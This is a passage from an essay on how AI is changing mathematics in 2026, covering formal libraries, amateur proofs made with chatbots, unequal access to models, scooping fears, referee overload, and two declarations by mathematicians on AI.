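But nobody has measured the threshold for a real field, and the classification suggests that it can be very low. The four people who understood the whole proof in 2015 still recruited others and published more volumes. They had secure jobs or pensions and belonged to a much larger community of algebraists, which the rule leaves out.

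The argument's last step, that nobody can learn a subject from texts once its experts are gone, is false as a general claim.

| What the texts contained | What happened after the experts died | Who revived it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese algebra of the 13th century | By 1550 the scholar Gu Yingxiang was leaving the key method out of his edition of a classic because he couldn't understand it | Mei Juecheng, in the 18th century, after learning European algebra |
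| Invariant theory | Few people studied the old methods in the mid-20th century | David Mumford, who used Hilbert's ideas in geometry in the 1960s, and later Gian-Carlo Rota and others |
| Thousands of formulas in Srinivasa Ramanujan's notebooks, nearly all without proofs | Ramanujan died in 1920, and mathematicians proved only some of them over the next 50 years | Bruce Berndt and colleagues, mostly between the 1970s and 1998 |

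People who had learned closely related mathematics from living teachers recovered all three subjects, but it took them decades or centuries. Mei recognized the Chinese method because it matched something he already knew, while Gu had much the same kind of text and could not understand it. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can list the subjects that no one ever revived.

A lost field can usually be recovered if its neighboring fields survive. A decline across the whole profession is therefore more dangerous than losing the same number of experts from a single field. If algebraic geometry had died along with invariant theory, there would have been no algebraic geometer like Mumford to find a use for Hilbert's papers.

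### Reviving a field with a library and an AI

AI could take over part of the neighbor's role. Gu had nobody to ask, but a student today can ask a model what an unfamiliar symbol means or why a step works. With a formal library, a reader who gets stuck can also rule out a false theorem as the reason. Some libraries link back to readable text. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November, covers a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, and permanent tags link its Lean code to the matching passages.

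AI systems can record some of what experts leave out. The Tsinghua system keeps a log of failed approaches so that its agents won't repeat them, according to 韩. Human mathematicians have almost never left such a record. But the log is meant for agents, and a list of thousands of failures isn't the same as an adviser's remark that a whole approach is hopeless.

A library of formal proofs also needs people to maintain it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that two of the 26 Lean files behind one small website no longer compiled under a new release of Lean. People can keep the old release, but then they can't easily combine the old proofs with new work. Testa's *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (March 2026) argued that a usable library needs short proofs and well-chosen lemmas, and that choosing them was still more an art than an automated process. Kevin Buzzard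 had funding to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when AI completed one in September. In a statement quoted on Hacker News, he said he still had work to do, including contributing to Lean's shared library.

An experiment could test whether written records and AI are enough to revive a field. A few doctoral students from another part of algebra could spend two years studying the classification of finite simple groups with the papers, the Lean files and the best AI available, but without talking to anyone who worked on it. Richard Lyons or Ronald Solomon, who both worked on the proof, could then ask them why it divides into the cases it does, or what they would try if one of the steps failed. Good answers would suggest that a later generation could recover a subject after its experts had died. The test needs examiners who know the proof deeply, and very few are left.

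## Who can obtain, check and use advanced mathematics

The students in that experiment would have every paper, every Lean file and the best AI available. Most people who want to learn or use advanced mathematics have much less, and AI may make some things easier for them and others harder.

This summer, for example, Levent Alpöge posted about 24,000 plus and minus signs on the social network X. According to the Washington Post, they described perpendicular directions in a 668-dimensional space, an arrangement that mathematicians believed possible but had never managed to construct. Anyone could read the post, and a programmer could check it because two lists of plus and minus signs represent perpendicular directions exactly when they agree in as many places as they differ. But the signs didn't show how Alpöge and Claude had found them, and would have been little help to anyone trying to construct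 something similar.

Access to mathematics can therefore mean being able to read a result, understand it, check it or produce new ones.

| Kind of access | How AI can widen it | How AI can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | It finds results buried in long books | Researchers may stop sharing unfinished work |
| Understanding | It answers questions at any hour | Some papers have authors who can't explain them |
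| Checking | Lean can certify a stranger's proof | Referees have too many papers to read |
| Producing | Amateurs have solved open problems | The strongest models are private, and heavy use is expensive |

### What amateurs have done

The best-known amateur result came from Liam Price, a 23-year-old in southwest England with no formal training in mathematics. In April he used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 in a collection of more than 1,000 by Paul Erdős, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* The problem, which Erdős posed in 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number evenly divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9.

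Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, feed ChatGPT's solution back to it, ask it to find its own errors, and have it try again until it reports that the proof looks correct. For problem 1196, Barreto also used software from the company Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, which certified it.

Seeing what was new about the proof required specialists. Earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability. ChatGPT worked directly with the numbers, and Tao noticed that its argument nevertheless contained a link between whole numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the argument to a chess opening that people overlooked because of their tastes and conventions. Someone who solves a problem as Price did has a correct proof but may not know why it matters or what else it could solve.

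In *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, Bhattacharya sees Price's success as a hint that mathematics may open up to anyone with persistence, imagination and the right tools. Other cases show how much depends on the tools. Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, told ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about flows through networks and kept prodding it when it failed. It eventually produced a counterexample, which he could check himself. The Post also cites a breakthrough by an Anthropic employee without a formal mathematical background, who obtained a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis partly by telling Claude to "keep going." But the employee used an internal version of Claude, so even a much better mathematician outside the company could not have done the same.

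Specialists sometimes add even more. One of OpenAI's ten summer results was a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate. The proof filled a gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly simplified it and built on it. Thom said the new concepts emerged when people engaged with the proof.

Successes like these are easier to find than failures, and nobody has counted the amateurs who produced wrong proofs. Some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions also reused known techniques. Um Sang-il of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told the news site iNews24 that more and more papers were coming from people outside mathematics, often with a counterexample to a small problem. He said these people often don't understand the mathematics and their papers are very hard to read. Still, a person without a degree can now add a correct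 and interesting result to mathematics, which used to be very rare.

### Answers when there is no expert nearby

Far more people want to learn or use existing mathematics than want to prove something new. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed doctoral students and postdocs, most of whom have experts nearby. Even these respondents reported that AI found technical lemmas in textbooks thousands of pages long, caught errors in their writing and taught a non-native speaker how mathematicians usually phrase things. Such help would probably be more useful to someone at a small university with no specialist in the field.

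That person is also less likely to notice when AI is wrong. One respondent asked AI about a small lemma from a current project. It correctly answered that the lemma was true, but described it as well known, couldn't produce the citations it had mentioned and gave a faulty proof. Another respondent found that AI kept using wrong definitions until explicitly corrected. The best current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a beginner would still have trouble catching the rest.

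Beginners may also get the least help with the hardest parts of a proof. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a readable version of the unit distance proof, said in August that the top models tend to overexplain the easy parts of an argument and hurry through the hard ones.

An engineer or a biologist may want only the answer, but Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that answers can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know. For example, an official who asks how high a river rises in an average year will get a correct answer that is useless for deciding the height of a flood wall. The official might get a warning about this from a good model, as they would from a good consultant, but they would still have to explain what the answer is for and recognize sound advice.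 Cohn's objection therefore matters most for people who have no mathematician to consult.

### Who can use the strongest models

OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved Navier–Stokes with models that outsiders couldn't use. The organizers of First Proof focused their June test on public models because most mathematicians can use them. The June scores therefore show what an ordinary mathematician could have achieved with AI at the time, which may be much less than what the companies could do.

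Once someone publishes a theorem, other people can read and check it even if the model that found it is secret. But without access to the model, they can't repeat the search or use the model to solve the next problem first. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology told Scientific American that companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal didn't publish the methods until more than a year later.

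Scale is another barrier. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of one agent working without a break. Each $2.4 million spent on such a project would buy 1,000 people a year of ChatGPT's $200-a-month subscription.

Many young mathematicians find even a subscription expensive. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 181 people described how they paid for one, and some named more than one source of funding.

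| Source of payment or access | Share of subscription users |
|---|---|
| Their own money | 62% |
| Department or university | 23% |
| Adviser or research group | 20% |
| Free access from an AI company | 12% |

One respondent feared that the job market would become a "class struggle" between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. The gap in what people can afford is wider between countries. In 2023 India set its standard fellowship for new doctoral students at 37,000 rupees a month, or roughly $400, so ChatGPT's top subscription would cost about half of that.

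Abbes and Miller (2026), in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, compare unequal access to AI models with journal subscriptions, which rich universities can afford and poorer ones often can't. Free preprints have eased the subscription problem without solving it. Abbes and Miller want governments to guarantee equal access to high-performance models.

A government could afford to buy subscriptions for researchers. At $2,400 each, subscriptions for the roughly 15,300 American doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics and statistics would cost about $37 million a year. That wouldn't pay for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, or for a model that isn't for sale. The government would also have to keep paying every year, whereas a preprint stays free once someone has posted it.

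OpenAI's offer of free access to up to 200,000 researchers could help far more people than such a program, as long as the company continues it. But an amateur like Price might not qualify, and a university that stopped budgeting for AI would have no money set aside for it if the offer ended.

### How a rumor can stop people from sharing

Mathematicians say a researcher has been scooped when someone else publishes a result the researcher was already working on. Free access to an AI model doesn't help a researcher who has just been scooped by someone using another model.

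In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) contrasts mathematics with biology, where researchers often keep discoveries to themselves until they have a finished product. Mathematicians share problems and even whole outlines of an approach with people they have just met. He suspects they could be this open because turning an outline into a proof usually took so much work. AI can do some of that work in hours.

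On September 8, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project had reached its full potential. He thought researchers might now have reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI's own effort began after such a rumor, although the company denies any ties between its solution and other research.

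A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change people's behavior. Suppose a researcher who describes an unfinished idea to ten people saves three months of work, because the listeners spot mistakes and suggest shortcuts. Losing the race to publish would cost 12 months. If each listener independently has a 1 percent chance of finishing first, the chance that at least one of them does is

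1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent,

and the expected loss is a little over one month. The researcher should give the talk. If AI raises each listener's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent,

and the expected loss is nearly five months, so it is better to say nothing. Telling one trusted colleague would still cost only about half a month on average. Researchers might therefore go on talking to their friends but stop giving seminars on unfinished work. A student at a remote university, who has no such friends and relies on recorded talks and preprints, would lose most.

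Some of this has started to happen. Auffinger, of Northwestern University, says colleagues have told him they will no longer post papers on the preprint server arXiv. He now advises his own students to be extra careful about discussing work in progress.

Several respondents to Brandenberger and colleagues described similar experiences. One lab had decided to solve a problem with little help from AI, but a visiting graduate student who had been shown its unfinished work privately sent the lab's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent lost a moderate result to a group that had used AI. A third said you can no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper.

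Fear of being scooped can also make people publish too early, so readers get the work sooner but in a worse state. Auffinger has seen trainees rush papers out because others could quickly carry out a strategy the trainees had already described.

These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured whether mathematicians as a whole now share less. The growth in arXiv submissions shows that many people are still posting papers, but submission counts don't record canceled talks or lists of open questions removed from the end of papers.

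Secrecy matters more when good problems are hard to replace, and Tao thinks they are becoming scarce. Anyone can make up an open problem, such as calculating some extremely distant digit of pi, but solving that one would probably teach nobody anything. Tao also complained that AI companies don't disclose their failures, so mathematicians can't tell which problems are still beyond AI. The later figure of about 4,000 problems posed for OpenAI's October release gives a success rate, but it doesn't identify the problems the model failed to solve, which a student choosing a thesis topic needs to know.

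Biologists have changed similar incentives. During the Human Genome Project, the Bermuda Principles called for laboratories to release DNA sequences rapidly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that data producers got proper recognition, and it gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent would be for mathematics. It would be harder to enforce, because sequencing a genome required a large laboratory with a funder, whereas anyone with an AI subscription can act on a mathematical rumor.

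### More papers than referees can read

AI has made checking proofs much fairer in one respect, since experts may now be able to confirm a theorem without trusting its author. Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, had to persuade experts to take him seriously, and mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Someone in his position today might be able to send them a Lean file to check.

Most papers are still written in ordinary prose, however, so people have to read them to check them. Castelvecchi reported in May that referees were already struggling to keep up with papers written by people, and that AI-generated papers were making the problem worse. Lauren Williams told him that AI can write something that looks convincing but takes a long time to check for mistakes.

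Editors can use AI to screen papers, but models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a model flags 80 percent of those papers along with 10 percent of the sound ones. It flags 310 papers, including 70 that are correct. Of the 690 that pass, 60 are still wrong, or about 9 percent. This would save referees a lot of work, but they would still have to read the papers that passed. Somebody would also have to find the 70 correct papers among those flagged, and an editor may be more willing to doubt the model when the author is a famous professor than when the author is an unknown amateur.

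Even when a proof comes with a Lean certificate, a referee has to decide whether the result is new, whether the author has credited earlier work and whether people can read the paper. An AI-generated paper held up one survey respondent's project, and even its human authors couldn't clarify it. Another respondent proposed that journals publish an article only if an author submits a video lecture explaining it. The same person suggested that AI companies hire people to write up their proofs, which would create jobs and ensure that someone had read the proofs.

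arXiv has no referees, but volunteer moderators check whether submissions are suitable. In October 2024 it received more than 24,000 papers, a record at the time. A year later its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because AI had made such papers so easy to write. In January 2026 arXiv also tightened its rules for first-time authors. A university email address is no longer enough by itself, so newcomers generally need an endorsement from an established author in their field. This probably keeps out many bad papers, but it also means that an amateur with a correct proof may need a specialist's help to post it.

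### The two declarations

Some mathematicians want common rules for the whole profession. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists, as one of the values to protect, that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. The declaration grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. Sixteen mathematicians and other scholars drafted and published it on June 2, 2026, and the Post reported in August that more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it.

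| Group | What the Leiden Declaration asks of it |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, trace and credit earlier ideas, and consider whether to use a tool at all |
| Mathematical organizations and funders | Insist on peer-reviewed publication, support research laboratories independent of industry, and help authors keep their work out of training data |
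| Governments | Regulate the AI industry, consult experts instead of relying on press releases, and pay for public computing |
| AI companies working with mathematicians | Meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another, and let employees speak openly about company policy |

Mathematicians can follow the first set of requests without anyone's permission, and journals can enforce some of them. Public computing would do more for people who can't afford to produce new results, but governments would have to pay for it. The drafters acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions.

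On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and that AI companies harm the subject by treating its problems as a benchmark. They warn that producing answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to write up a proof properly or cite earlier work. They accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding, but unlike the Leiden group, they recommend no specific measures. More than 7,200 people signed within five days.

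Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with the medalists that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The attempt failed, but it helped him understand polynomials later. He objects that the medalists treat understanding as the right goal and solving problems as only a means to it. Many mathematicians, including Gowers, are closer to the opposite view, and he doesn't want to tell them their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and sometimes early access to its models, but has never paid him.

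Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains sharper replies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, thinks nobody should be surprised that corporations have commercial aims. He points out that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, and says the medalists wasted a chance to push for change. The criticism is fair, because senior mathematicians could change how they hire without any company's consent.

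Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well." He points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody mourns that GPS now does it without any skill from the user. He also notes that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood. The GPS comparison works for people who need a theorem only as a tool, since a sailor wants to know the ship's position and not how to calculate it. But it doesn't answer the medalists' concern about people who study mathematics to find out why something is true.

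Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agrees with the medalists about what mathematics is for. He told the Post in August that it is "only interesting insofar as mathematicians are learning from it." The medalists' dispute with OpenAI is mainly about how the company chooses problems and announces results.

### Refusing to use AI

Some mathematicians avoid AI altogether. One, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, prefers to think about mathematical ideas without AI and compares them to children, who need years of care. Some respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues gave ethical reasons for avoiding it. One named deepfakes, plagiarism and environmental damage, and would use AI only if regulation solved all or most of these problems. The Leiden group warns mathematicians that they could become complicit in technologies used for warfare and mass surveillance.

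People who work without AI keep practicing the skills it might replace, whatever their colleagues do. It is harder to show that one person's refusal reduces the harm AI does elsewhere, and refusing can put that person at a disadvantage. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI but feels pressure to keep up with faster colleagues, and would gladly follow a rule that applied to the whole field. Another doesn't use AI but worries that someone else will use it to solve whatever problem the respondent chooses to work on. A third objected that taxpayers fund much of this research and may expect mathematicians to use efficient tools.

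Refusal can achieve more when many people act together. In August, students at Caltech asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a "Mathathon," in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems. Anthropic agreed, though the students had expected a much smaller offer, and OpenAI pledged the same amount. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against the event, and about as many people applied to compete or judge. The letter's supporters feared that AI companies would take credit for the students' work and that the event would produce many bad papers.

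Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the organizers and their critics to talk. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organizers stopped working together, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao provided support instead. The organizers then planned a new event for mid-November, in which students would look for new proofs of old results. Participants would still have 40 hours to work on the problems, but some teams would spend another two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

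The new format lets students do original work without taking anyone's open problem, and gives other people something better to read. One of the organizers had begun collecting long proofs that are hard to understand, including Feit and Thompson's, which takes up an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.
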